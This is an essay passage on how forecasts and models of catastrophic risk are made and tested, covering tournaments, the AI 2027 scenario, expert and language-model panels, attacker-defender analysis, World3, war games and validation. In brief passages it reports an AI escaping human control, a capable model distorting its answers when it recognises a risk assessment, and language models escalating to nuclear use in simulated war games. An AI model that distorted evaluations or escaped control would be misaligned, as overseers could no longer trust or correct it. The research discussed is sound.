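Forecasters erred in the other direction on green technology, where they were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which supports using a panel rather than a single expert.

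Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions are a poor test of the ability to forecast catastrophes, because a rule that always predicts no change would have an excellent record until a nuclear war began.

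The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-run risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. If the best near-term forecasters had clustered around high or low estimates, that would have been a modest reason to move towards those estimates. The result is weak evidence that accuracy and views on long-run risk are unrelated, since 38 questions can't separate good forecasters from lucky ones very well. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments fit this subject badly because feedback is slow and good proxies for the long run are hard to find.

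### Grading a scenario by its early dates

A forecaster can also write a long-range prediction as a dated story, so that readers can check its early predictions. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. In early 2026, the authors judged that measurable progress in 2025 had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of their qualitative predictions for the year were on schedule.

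To its credit, the scenario makes numerical predictions that could be proved wrong, although its authors graded them themselves. But 2025 is the most ordinary part of the scenario, and the predictions for that year could be right even if both of its important claims are wrong. Those claims are that AI will greatly speed up its own development and that it may then escape human control.

A physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model behind the dates. In one version of that model, the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes $T$ months, infinitely many doublings take

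$$T + 0.9T + 0.81T + \dots = 10T$$

In the model, if the first doubling takes five months, AI can handle tasks of any length within fifty months. This limit is the same whether AI starts from tasks that take an hour or a second. Titotal objected that the result came from the assumed shape of the curve, which had little support from data.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms but defended the curve's general shape. He argued that if AI will eventually do everything that people can, at some point no task will be too long for it, and steady doubling would never get there. This is a fair reason to expect the curve to steepen eventually, but it gives no reason to think that the steepening has started or that 10% is the right figure, and the date depends on both. The authors replaced the model in December 2025.

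### Why scoring fails for rare events

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance in each trial and another gives it 1%. Every trial without the event favours the first forecaster, but only by a factor of $0.999/0.99$, or about 1.009. The number of event-free trials needed to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1 is

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{\ln(0.999/0.99)} \approx 331$$

If each trial is a year, this takes more than three centuries, even if the risk stays constant. Settling the tournament's disagreement about extinction would take longer. Humanity would have to survive about 58 periods as long as 2022 to 2100, or some 4,500 years, before the evidence favoured the superforecasters' 1% over the experts' 6% by 20 to 1. A single event would be stronger evidence, since it favours a 1% estimate over 0.1% by ten to one, but nobody would be left to use that evidence if the event were extinction.

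An organiser could get 331 trials much sooner by asking about 331 unrelated, very unlikely events. This would be worth doing because many people have little feel for the difference between 1% and 0.1%, and the test would expose forecasters who use "1%" to mean "almost certainly not". But it would test only a forecaster's general habits with small numbers, so someone could pass and still be wrong about nuclear war for reasons particular to nuclear war.

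### Language models as experts

Because human panels are slow and scarce, researchers have started using language models to simulate experts. Lorenz and Fritz gave each of five simulated panellists a different professional background, and used another model as the facilitator when there was more than one round. The true values of the probabilities they wanted to estimate are unknown, so they first tested the panel on a task with a known answer. They gave it the scores of various AI agents on cybersecurity benchmarks, withheld one score, and asked the panel to estimate it.

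For the two leading models Lorenz and Fritz tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents' scores. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell sharply, and on two of the three benchmarks it was negative. The predictions evidently relied on prior information about the agents as well as patterns in the scores. But the models' stated ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, and on one benchmark the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the models had been shown. Estimating an unprecedented risk always requires similar extrapolation beyond known cases.

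Comparisons with human experts give similar results. Murray and others asked two human panels how likely attackers were to develop working malware with the help of AI systems of different abilities. The two panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one of them. When human panels disagree this much, it isn't hard to land near one of them, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. Both models estimated that ice sheets would add about half as much to sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming as the human median. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

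Simulated panels also contain less variety than they appear to. After one round of feedback, estimates from panellists with different backgrounds but the same underlying model differed by only half a percentage point, while estimates from the same panellist run on two different models still differed by more than four. Five simulated experts are therefore closer to one opinion than to five, and their agreement shouldn't make anyone more confident. They are better used to rerun a study cheaply. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ice-sheet exercise with measurements published after the human study, and GPT-5.1 lowered its estimates by 11% to 28%. They also traced one odd result on ransom payments to an ambiguous question, reworded it and asked again.

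Using language models to estimate the risk from AI creates a problem that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls "epistemic circularity", because the systems making the estimates have the same design as the systems being assessed. If language models overlook something that language models can do, their estimates will overlook it too. A more capable system might also recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and distort its answers, which would make the estimates least trustworthy for the systems that most need assessing.

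Human experts and the language models that simulate them may agree and both be wrong, since the models learned from what people have written and may repeat a common mistake. Murray and colleagues concede that comparing the two can't exclude this possibility. They propose using their risk models to predict the results of experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks, and registering the predictions before anyone runs the experiments. The results could then reveal errors in both human and simulated experts' estimates, at least for the steps of an attack that researchers can safely try.

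## Modelling people and institutions that respond

An experiment that measures how much an AI system helps somebody through one step of a cyberattack can't show whether that person would switch to a different attack once defenders had strengthened that step. Attackers base their choices partly on what they believe about the defenders, who are also guessing what the attackers will do. When people respond to each other like this, a probability that analysts measured in the past may change as soon as somebody acts on it.

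Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas about the models governments used to compare economic policies. Suppose unemployment is 5% whenever inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. If people have long expected 2% inflation, the records will show 5% unemployment in years with 2% inflation and 4% in years with 4% inflation. A government might conclude that permanent inflation of 6% would reduce unemployment to 3%. But once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%, because the pattern in the records depended on a policy that the government has now abandoned. Lucas wanted economists to model how people make decisions, since a change of policy is less likely to alter their goals than their habits.

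### Attackers who choose their target

Suppose an attacker can strike one of two equally valuable targets, with a 40% chance of success at A and 35% at B. The attacker prefers A, so the defender halves the chance of success there to 20%. In an event tree that assumes the attacker still strikes A, the risk falls by 50%. If the attacker notices the new defences and switches to B, the risk falls only to 35%, a cut of 12.5%.

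The first five percentage points of protection at A would have achieved the same result, because the attacker moves as soon as A becomes harder than B. If the defender can divide the same twenty points between the targets, taking 12.5 points off A and 7.5 off B leaves both at 27.5%, whether or not the attacker notices the change. Putting all twenty points into A is better only if the attacker is more likely than not to miss the change.

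The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used an event tree to rank 28 biological agents in its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism. Experts supplied the probabilities of the terrorists' choices. In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council objected that DHS was treating these choices as random events, like natural disasters, although terrorists look for weak defences and adjust their plans. The committee wanted the probability of each choice to be "an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts would specify what terrorists want and what they can observe, and a model would then calculate which attack suits them best. The committee also argued that all the assessment's assumptions would change after a first attack, so DHS couldn't use the same numbers for a series of attacks. It recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

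Replying to a draft of the report, DHS (2008) said that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they gave their probabilities. It also objected that the committee's alternatives assumed terrorists always know which attack would do the most damage, which the US government itself couldn't always predict, even after a decade of work on simulations. A realistic model would need to include the damage that terrorists *expect* to do, and there was no data on that. This is a good objection, because the committee was proposing to replace the assumption that terrorists never respond with an assumption that they have perfect foresight.

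Steven Bennett, who managed the DHS assessment, continued the argument in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010). He and his colleagues maintain that experts can estimate attack probabilities for the current defences and reassess them whenever the defences change. They concede that it is "next to impossible" to find out whether terrorists have noticed a new defence or changed their plans because of it, so they suggest showing decision-makers both the old and the new estimates.

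Gerald Brown, a member of the committee, and the risk analyst Tony Cox replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They describe an attacker who knows how the defender ranks five possible attacks. If the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail, this response makes the ranking wrong. If the attacker instead tries whichever attack the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, the ranking is right only because the attacker followed it, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

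Keeping the ranking secret would prevent both problems, but attackers may also learn things that the defender doesn't know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. The table gives the expected number of deaths.

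| What the attacker can find out first | Defend only against B | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |

In the second case, the attacker switches to A whenever B would fail, so defending only against B is no longer the best choice. The defender's probabilities for A and B were correct, but they did not account for what the attacker could learn.

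Reassessing the probabilities, as Ezell and colleagues suggest, seems workable when a government is considering one or two precautions. With hundreds of possible combinations of precautions, experts would have to guess the attacker's response to each one. A model of the attacker's choices produces those responses automatically, but its accuracy depends on its assumptions about the attacker's goals and knowledge. An analyst who is unsure of these can at least calculate the risk both for an attacker who never adapts and for one who adapts perfectly. In the first example, this puts the risk between 20% and 35% after the defender halves the chance at A.

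Many security assessments use a simpler formula, in which risk is the product of threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the loss if it does). Cox (2008) objects in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula ignores correlations between the three. Suppose an attack on a building has an 80% chance of success on half of all days and a 20% chance on the rest, and there is a 10% chance that somebody attacks it this year. Multiplying that 10% by the average success rate of 50% gives a 5% chance of a successful attack. But if the attacker waits for a day when the success rate is 80%, the chance is 8%.

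Cox also points out that the risks to separate targets can't be added to get a total risk. If a group can attack only one of ten buildings, protecting one building may raise the risk to the other nine. A government therefore can't work out how to divide its budget just by ranking targets by score, and the scores are subjective and ambiguous. Cox prefers models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence for which that response does the least harm.

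### Deterrence games and unified states

To build a game model of deterrence, an analyst lists the players, their choices and how much each player values each outcome. The analyst then looks for an equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing its own strategy. In the game known as chicken, two states in a crisis each decide whether to stand firm or back down. If only one backs down, it loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both back down, nothing changes. If both stand firm, they fight a war that costs each of them $D$. A state does equally well from either choice when the other stands firm with a probability $p$ such that

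$$(1-p) - Dp = -p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1}{D}$$

If both states stand firm with this probability, the chance of war is $1/D^2$. Making war ten times worse makes it a hundred times less likely, which is a simple version of the argument that larger arsenals keep the peace. (The game also has two equilibria in which one particular side always backs down, and the mathematics alone doesn't show which equilibrium real states would reach.)

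The game treats each state as a single rational decision-maker, but real governments don't always behave like one. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison used the crisis to argue that government actions often result from organisational routines and bargaining between officials.

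To see whether this idealization matters, suppose that in each crisis there is also a 0.5% chance that somebody starts a war whatever the leaders decide. The expected loss is the chance of war multiplied by the harm it would cause.

| Cost of war | Chance of war, full control | Expected loss | Chance of war, imperfect control | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.10 | 1.5% | 0.15 |
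| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.51% | 0.51 |

Larger arsenals reduce the expected loss tenfold if leaders have full control, but more than triple it if control is imperfect. The 0.5% figure is only an illustration, but larger arsenals increase the expected loss at any figure above about 0.1%. The record of near misses can't show whether the true figure is above that threshold.

Researchers can test parts of such a game by having volunteers play it for money. These experiments show whether people reason as the theory assumes, though with far less at stake than in a nuclear crisis. Testing the game against history is harder because nobody can observe how much a government valued each outcome. If the analyst infers those values from what the state did, for example by concluding that a state that backed down can't have cared much about the dispute, the game will fit every crisis. For a fair test, the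 analyst would have to estimate the values from other evidence before looking at what the state did.

### World3 and its turning point

Some disasters build up over decades without anybody choosing them. Sabin Roman, in a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), argues that a full explanation of a collapse must include the internal dynamics that made the society vulnerable, even if the collapse had an outside cause such as a war. The best-known system model of such dynamics is World3, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

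The inputs to World3 are starting values and parameters for population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. A computer works forward from 1900 to 2100, using the state of each sector to update the others. Investment creates industrial capital, which allows more investment, so output grows exponentially. As resources run down, extracting them takes more capital, which leaves less for food, services and new investment. Output then falls, followed by population. The model's builders meant the resulting curves to show patterns of behaviour, not to predict dates. Four of the scenarios have received most of the attention:

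| Scenario | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse as resources run out |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Also exceptionally fast technical progress | Declines from the cost of technology, but no collapse |
| Stabilised world | Also smaller families and a limit on industrial output | Population stabilises and welfare stays high |

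Economists such as Robert Solow objected that World3 had no prices. In a real economy, scarcity makes a resource more expensive, and people use less of it or look for substitutes. The model's defenders replied that real prices leave out much of the cost of pollution, and that the technology scenario already assumes substantial innovation. But in that scenario the modeller decides how fast technology improves. World3 can therefore show what would happen if people responded in a certain way, but not whether they would. The National Research Council criticized the bioterrorism assessment on similar grounds.

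Graham Turner compared the 1972 scenarios with real data in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and each time the closest match was business as usual. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) used newer data and a later version of the model, and the closest matches were business as usual 2 and comprehensive technology. Growth halts in both scenarios within about a decade, but only business as usual 2 ends in collapse. Stabilised world fitted worst, though Herrington found that the absolute differences were often small, because the four scenarios diverge much more after 2020.

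A good fit before the turning point therefore tests the growth part of the model. This test has some value because World3 could have failed it. But the collapse depends on relations that have little effect until conditions become extreme, such as how much harder extraction gets when few resources are left, so data from a period of growth contain very little information about them.

The quantities that set off the collapse are also the hardest to measure. *Understanding Global Systems Today* (Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues, 2015) says researchers can't easily assess non-renewable resources and persistent pollution with the available data. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) uses carbon dioxide concentration in place of pollution and fossil fuel consumption in place of resources, and compares only their yearly changes because the units differ. But knowing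 how fast people are burning fuel doesn't reveal how much is left, and the first two scenarios differ mainly in how much there was to begin with.

Besides comparing scenarios, Nebel and colleagues used a computer to repeatedly adjust 35 of the model's parameters to fit about fifty years of data. This reduced the overall error by 18% compared with the business-as-usual scenario. The error for industrial output fell by about two-fifths, but the error for human welfare doubled. The recalibrated model still shows a collapse, though most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later.

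An improvement of this size isn't surprising with so many parameters to adjust. The persistence of the collapse is more interesting, but every version used the same equations, so a structural mistake would affect all of them. It would also be useful to search for parameter values that fit nearly as well without a collapse. If there are many, the data don't support the collapse, even though the best-fitting version has one.

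Later data will provide a better test if modellers say in advance what would count as failure. A newsletter article, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, argues that the recalibrated model implied a severe slump by 2025, and that world vehicle production shows no sign of one. That is only one industry, and a delay of a few years wouldn't refute a model of long-term patterns. But if modellers recalibrate whenever the collapse doesn't happen, continued growth can never count against the model.

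### Simulated people and war games

In an agent simulation, the modeller writes rules for individual people or organisations and specifies the starting population and the contacts between its members. A computer then works out what happens when these thousands or millions of agents interact. The output is a history of the whole group, or a range of histories if chance plays a part. Modellers usually test a simulation by comparing this output with a real history, such as weekly infection counts.

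Models with different rules for how people behave can produce the same history. Suppose each infected person passes a disease to three others, until people reduce their contacts by 70% and the number falls to 0.9. One simulation might assume that people stay at home because they fear the disease, and another that they do so because the government has ordered them to. If the order came in the same week that people became afraid, both simulations fit the data equally well.

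If the government lifts the order while infections are still high, people in the first simulation stay at home anyway, and new cases per round fall by 27% over three rounds of infection. In the second, people go out again, and new cases per round rise to 27 times their initial number over the same period. The match with history gave no reason to prefer either forecast. To tell the rules apart, researchers would need other evidence, such as data from regions where people became afraid well before their government acted. The Lucas critique applies here too, since the overall pattern may not hold if policy changes.

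A war game replaces the rules with human players. Organisers write a scenario, assign roles and decide the consequences of each move. The output is a record of what the players did and why. A war game can reveal options that its designers hadn't thought of, but a few sessions aren't enough to estimate how often real leaders would choose them. Organisers can rerun the game with other players to see whether the result depended on who took part, though they can't recreate the fear and responsibility of a real crisis.

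Researchers can easily rerun war games hundreds of times with language models. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run simulated countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The experiment had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have been more restrained.

Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in the same year, using 214 national security experts and a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled those of the human teams but differed significantly in particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the models simulated a discussion within a team, the players agreed far too easily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the result.

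Newer models may behave differently, but it is a serious flaw in a simulated war game if the players' personalities don't affect what they do, because how a crisis ends may depend on who is in charge. Even a model that matched human players perfectly would only be a cheaper way to learn what people do in war games, which may not be what they would do in a war.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

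A model can also affect its target when people learn of its results. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) use as their main example the Covid-19 projections that Imperial College London published in March 2020. They argue that the model may have influenced the epidemic through scientific advisers, the government and the public.

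Two days after British advisers first discussed the projections, they stopped offering the government a choice of measures and recommended closing schools immediately. A graph showing how far demand for intensive care would exceed capacity may have prompted the change. The government also moved to much stricter measures. Van Basshuysen and colleagues acknowledge that the projections' effect on the public is more speculative. People in many places reduced their contacts before any order, but they may have been reacting to news of infections rather than to a model.

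Such effects make it easy to score a forecast unfairly. Suppose a model projects 100,000 deaths if nothing changes and 40,000 if schools close. The government closes the schools, and 50,000 people die. The fair comparison is with the projection for school closures, which was 10,000 deaths too low. Critics may instead use the 100,000 figure and say that the model was wrong by a factor of two, but that projection assumed nothing would change. Van Basshuysen and colleagues distinguish such a projection from a prediction, which is a claim about what will happen.

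This comparison doesn't test the claim that closing schools would save 60,000 lives. One proposal is to score the predicted *difference* between the two policies, but researchers would have to estimate how many people would have died without the closure, perhaps from similar places that closed schools later. People's voluntary precautions complicate both comparisons. If modellers keep the original code, they can rerun it using the contacts people actually had. Any error that disappears came from the assumptions about behaviour rather than from elsewhere in the model.

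Forecasters can also try to include the public's reaction in the forecast. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, studied when a public prediction can still come true. Suppose 100,000 people will die if nobody publishes a forecast, and every two deaths in a published forecast frighten people enough to prevent one. If the forecast is $F$, the number of deaths is

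$$100{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{2}F$$

A forecast of 100,000 deaths leads to 50,000, so it is wrong. Only a forecast of about 66,700 comes true. If people's response changes abruptly at some forecast level, there may be no accurate forecast. For example, if any forecast of 50,000 or more leads to 20,000 deaths, and any lower forecast leads to 80,000, every public forecast will be wrong.

In the first case, nearly 17,000 more people die with the accurate forecast than with the inaccurate one. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think that a model's good effects should count in its favour in retrospect, just as nobody blames a doctor whose warning leads a patient to stop smoking and avoid a heart attack. But they reject designing or choosing a model for the reaction it will produce, because this would undermine its value as evidence. Exaggeration could also make people less willing to believe the next warning.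 Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that doubts about the Imperial projections may have contributed to the British government's refusal in autumn 2020 to impose a short lockdown its advisers were urging.

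## What validation can establish

The tests a model has passed partly determine how far a government should rely on the model's next warning. No single test covers everything, so modellers use a series of them, each able to reveal a different kind of mistake.

Suppose a research group wants to estimate how many people would starve if a disaster halved the world's grain harvest for a year. Its model has one component for crops, one for trade and one for how people share food within a country. The world's harvest has never fallen by half, so the group can't test the model on the case it cares about. But it can still carry out these checks:

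| Check | In the food model | What failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Verification of the code | Confirm that grain eaten, stored and wasted adds up to the harvest plus opening stocks | The program contains a mistake, though the theory behind it may be right |
| Tests of components | Compare the crop component with field trials in which plants get less light | That component is wrong, at least in the conditions of the trials |
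| Calibration | Adjust the trade component to fit prices in the 1990s | If no plausible parameters fit, the structure is probably wrong |
| Prediction of held-back data | Forecast prices for 2000 to 2006 without having used them in calibration | The calibration fitted accidents of the 1990s, or conditions have changed |
| Proxy test | Forecast the crisis of 2007–08, when several governments restricted exports and the price of rice roughly tripled | Something that matters mainly under stress is missing or wrong |
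| Sensitivity analysis | Vary each uncertain input across its plausible range | The answer depends heavily on something nobody knows well |

Modellers often verify a program by running it on a problem simple enough to solve exactly by hand and comparing the answers. This finds many mistakes, but it can't cover the cases they care about, because people write simulations for problems that nobody can solve exactly. Catastrophe models also always run in unusual conditions, and Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, adds that some errors appear only in such conditions, while modellers generally verify their programs for normal ones.

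Held-back data provide a fair test only once. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, report that hydrologists typically find a poor match with these data and adjust the model again. The held-back data then become part of the calibration, so a real test would need new data. Rykiel considers the test strongest when modellers make their forecast before anyone collects the data.

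Sometimes the data are at fault when a model and observations disagree. Rykiel cites a case in which researchers spent two months re-analysing a model before finding that they had misinterpreted the observations. *Algorithm for Model Validation*, by Sornette, Davis and colleagues, describes a simulation of a shock wave hitting two columns of dense gas. The simulation produced a bridge of material between the two resulting swirls. Earlier experiments had shown no bridge, but better measurements later revealed one.

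Unlike the other checks on a model's content, sensitivity analysis involves no comparison with the world. It can show which unknown quantities most need further research. But if the food model contains no export bans, varying its parameters will never show that export bans matter.

### Why passing a test isn't proof

Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. They use "verify" to mean establishing that the model is true, which is much more than checking its code.

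Their first reason is that natural systems are open, meaning that something outside the model can always affect the outcome. They give the example of someone who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but she goes out because her mother has died. Her statement was sincere but incomplete, and no list of exceptions could have made it complete. Groundwater models also depend on how easily water passes through rock, which hydrologists measure in a few places and estimate everywhere else. To measure it everywhere, they would have to dig up the site.

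Different models can also fit the same data, sometimes because two errors cancel out. Suppose the world grows 100 units of grain and feeds 20 to animals, which leaves 80 for people. A model with a harvest of 130 units and 50 for animals also leaves 80, so it fits the records of what people eat in ordinary years. If a disaster halves the harvest and farmers stop feeding grain to animals, the errors no longer cancel. People then have 50 units, but the model predicts 65.

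The last part of the argument concerns the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If the woman in the example is at home revising her paper, it doesn't follow that it is raining, because she might have stayed in on a sunny day. Similarly, a model of the grain trade that forecast the price rise of 2007–08 isn't necessarily correct, even though a correct model would have forecast it.

This logic applies to all of science, so by itself it gives no special reason to distrust models of catastrophes. Oreskes and colleagues accept that successful predictions confirm a model to some degree, and that many varied successes confirm it more than a few similar ones. Their evidence from hydrology is more worrying. It comes from a review of five studies that compared the forecasts of groundwater models with what later happened. The models had all matched past data, but none had predicted the future accurately.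 Some modellers had misunderstood the system, and others had failed to anticipate changes in it or had calibrated their models on records too short to show the range of natural conditions. Five studies are a small sample, but they show that a model can match past data well and still forecast poorly, even when it isn't forecasting a catastrophe.

Oreskes and colleagues also object to the word "validated" because it encourages people to look for a positive result. One group working on the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada said the first step of validation was to develop a strategy for demonstrating compliance with the regulations, a step that assumes the store will comply.

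### Good enough for what?

Rykiel replies that validation was never supposed to prove a model true. He defines a validated model as one that meets stated performance requirements and is therefore acceptable for its intended use. Modellers have to specify the purpose, the requirements and the conditions of use before testing the model. A model might pass for one purpose and fail for another, and if the conditions change, they have to validate it again. Rykiel also points out that "confirm" and "validate" are synonyms in the dictionary, so replacing one with the other doesn't settle anything.

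Sornette and colleagues reply similarly that a test can reject a hypothesis or fail to reject it, but can never prove it true, as statisticians have taught for decades. People can still come to trust a hypothesis more as it survives more tests.

Both sides therefore agree that tests give partial support, and much of their disagreement is about the word "validation". But Oreskes and colleagues had already raised a more serious objection to Rykiel's kind of definition. Some scientists working on Yucca Mountain said that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, which in their case was showing compliance with federal regulations. Showing compliance is no reassurance if the regulations are too weak. A model can pass because whoever chose the requirements made them easy to meet. According to Rykiel, the most common problem is that modellers don't state any requirements. This is worse,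 because nobody can then check whether the requirements were easy.

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues in *Model Evaluation* that people should judge models by their adequacy for particular purposes, which she distinguishes from how accurately they represent the world. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) gives an example from climate science. Scientists using CMIP6, an international collection of climate simulations, gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating certain other quantities. If they had given each model a single overall grade, they would have had to discard useful information or keep misleading estimates of warming.

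This standard is harder to apply when the people who produce data or build a model don't know what others will use it for. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, makes this point about data, using an example from research on microbial communities. Similarly, a group that built the food model to forecast prices for grain traders may have tested it thoroughly for that purpose, but a government that uses it to plan for famine can't rely on those tests.

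Rykiel gives modellers four options when a model fails a test: recalibrate it, change its structure, restrict its use to conditions in which it passes, or reject it. Restricting its use is often sensible, since a food model that works only in ordinary years is still useful in those years. But restriction doesn't help people who need a model of catastrophe, because it excludes the only case they want the model for.

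Validation can be easier when a model has a modest purpose. Suppose a government will build emergency grain stores if a disaster would kill more than one million people without them, and the model's estimate is 50 million. The model could overstate the deaths by a factor of forty and still be adequate for this decision, though not for deciding how much grain to store.

### Similarity instead of truth

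Scientists usually test a theory by asking whether the evidence makes it more likely to be true. This makes little sense for an idealized model, because its makers already know that it is false. In *Validating Idealized Models*, Weisberg proposes that scientists instead test the claim that the model is similar to its target, to a certain degree and for a certain purpose. This claim can be true even if the model is full of deliberate distortions, and scientists can look for evidence of it in the usual way.

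To measure similarity, Weisberg lists the features of the model and the target and gives each one a weight. In simplified form, the similarity is

$$S = \frac{\text{weight of shared features}}{\text{weight of shared features} + \text{weight of unshared features}}$$

The similarity score is 1 if the model and the target share every feature on the list and 0 if they share none. The features include both patterns of behaviour and the mechanisms that cause them, and the modeller's purpose determines which ones count. A modeller who wants to show how something *could* happen needs a model that reproduces the pattern, whatever the mechanism. A modeller who wants to isolate the main cause needs a mechanism that really operates in the target, but can leave out most of the others.

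Weisberg's main example is the beech forest that once covered much of central Europe. It was patchy, with trees of different ages and species growing in different places, and ecologists wanted to know why. The forest's growth cycle takes centuries, so they couldn't easily find out by experiment. Christian Wissel built a model in which each square of a grid passes from open ground to birch, then to mixed woodland, then to mature beech, and back to open ground when the beech dies. The death of a beech also exposes the tree to its north to strong sunlight, which can kill that tree. The grid becomes patchy even if the starting arrangement is random. A later model called BEFORE added tree height, crown width and occasional storms.

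Suppose we list four features of the forest: patchiness, the cycle of growth, tree height and storm damage. Wissel's model has only the first two. An ecologist who wants to explain the patches might give those two a weight of 4 each and the other two 1 each, so the model scores 0.8. Somebody who wants to know how quickly the forest recovers from a storm might reverse the weights, and the model would score 0.2.

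BEFORE's builders considered it validated partly because it produced realistic patches and local cycles of growth that they hadn't written into its rules. The model also produced a new result, that the forest takes about a hundred years to recover from an extreme storm. Weisberg says that validation alone doesn't justify believing this result. The result shows only what would happen in a forest with the model's structure, and validation gives a reason to think that a real forest is similar enough. Ecologists also have to vary the idealizations, because the hundred-year figure might depend on one of them. In the best-known equations for predators and prey, for example, the two populations rise and fall in equal cycles forever, but the cycles die away if the modeller adds any limit on how large a population can grow.

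Weisberg's account improves on asking whether a model is true, but it is hard to use for catastrophes. He suggests that theory can sometimes supply the weights, as fluid mechanics does for models of the atmosphere. Where theory is weaker, as it often is in biology and the social sciences, modellers have to discover which features matter as they work. For the halved harvest, the features that deserve the most weight are probably those that appear only in a severe shortage, such as how governments behave when their own people are hungry. There is little evidence about whether the model shares these features, so a calculated score would be mostly guesswork. Listing the features would still help readers see that the group has evidence of similarity for prices but very little for panic.

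### Keeping a running score

Sornette and colleagues propose a way to record how trust in a model changes from test to test. The modeller begins with a level of trust $V$, which can be set at 1 because only changes matter. After each experiment, the modeller compares the model's prediction with the result, grades the match and multiplies the trust by a number $F$. The new level becomes the starting point for the next test. The simplest formula they give is

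$$\frac{V_{\text{after}}}{V_{\text{before}}} = F = \left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{c}$$

Here $p$ measures how well the model fits the observation, $q$ is the corresponding figure for all other conceivable models, and $c$ measures how new and important the test is. If the model fits better than the alternatives, trust rises, and it rises more if the test is important. In their examples they use a different formula:

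$$F = \left[\frac{\tanh\left(\frac{p}{q}+\frac{1}{c}\right)}{\tanh\left(1+\frac{1}{c}\right)}\right]^4$$

The function $\tanh$ rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so even a perfect result can't quite triple the trust. A bad failure on an important test can reduce the trust almost to nothing.

They applied this to a simple earthquake model, in which stress builds up across a grid and sets off avalanches. They had no formal statistics for most of the tests, so they graded the fit as poor (0.1), marginal (1), good (10) or perfect, and the importance as 1, 10 or 100.

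| What the model should reproduce | Importance | Fit | Multiplier | Trust so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern in earthquake sizes | 10 | Perfect | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Clusters of foreshocks and aftershocks | 100 | Good | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| The rates of foreshocks and aftershocks over time | 1 | Poor | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| More aftershocks after larger earthquakes | 10 | Good | 2.4 | 7.9 |
| The number of foreshocks before larger earthquakes | 1 | Marginal | 1 | 7.9 |
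| Where aftershocks begin | 10 | Good | 2.4 | 18.8 |
| Earthquakes occurring along faults | 100 | Poor | 0.0004 | 0.0075 |

After six tests, the model seemed fairly well validated. It failed the last one badly because real earthquakes cluster along faults, and the model has no equivalent of faults. Sornette and colleagues conclude that it can't realistically predict earthquakes but can still illustrate some of their statistical properties. The final score of 0.0075 doesn't express this judgement of adequacy for purpose, since a single number can't be high for one use and low for another.

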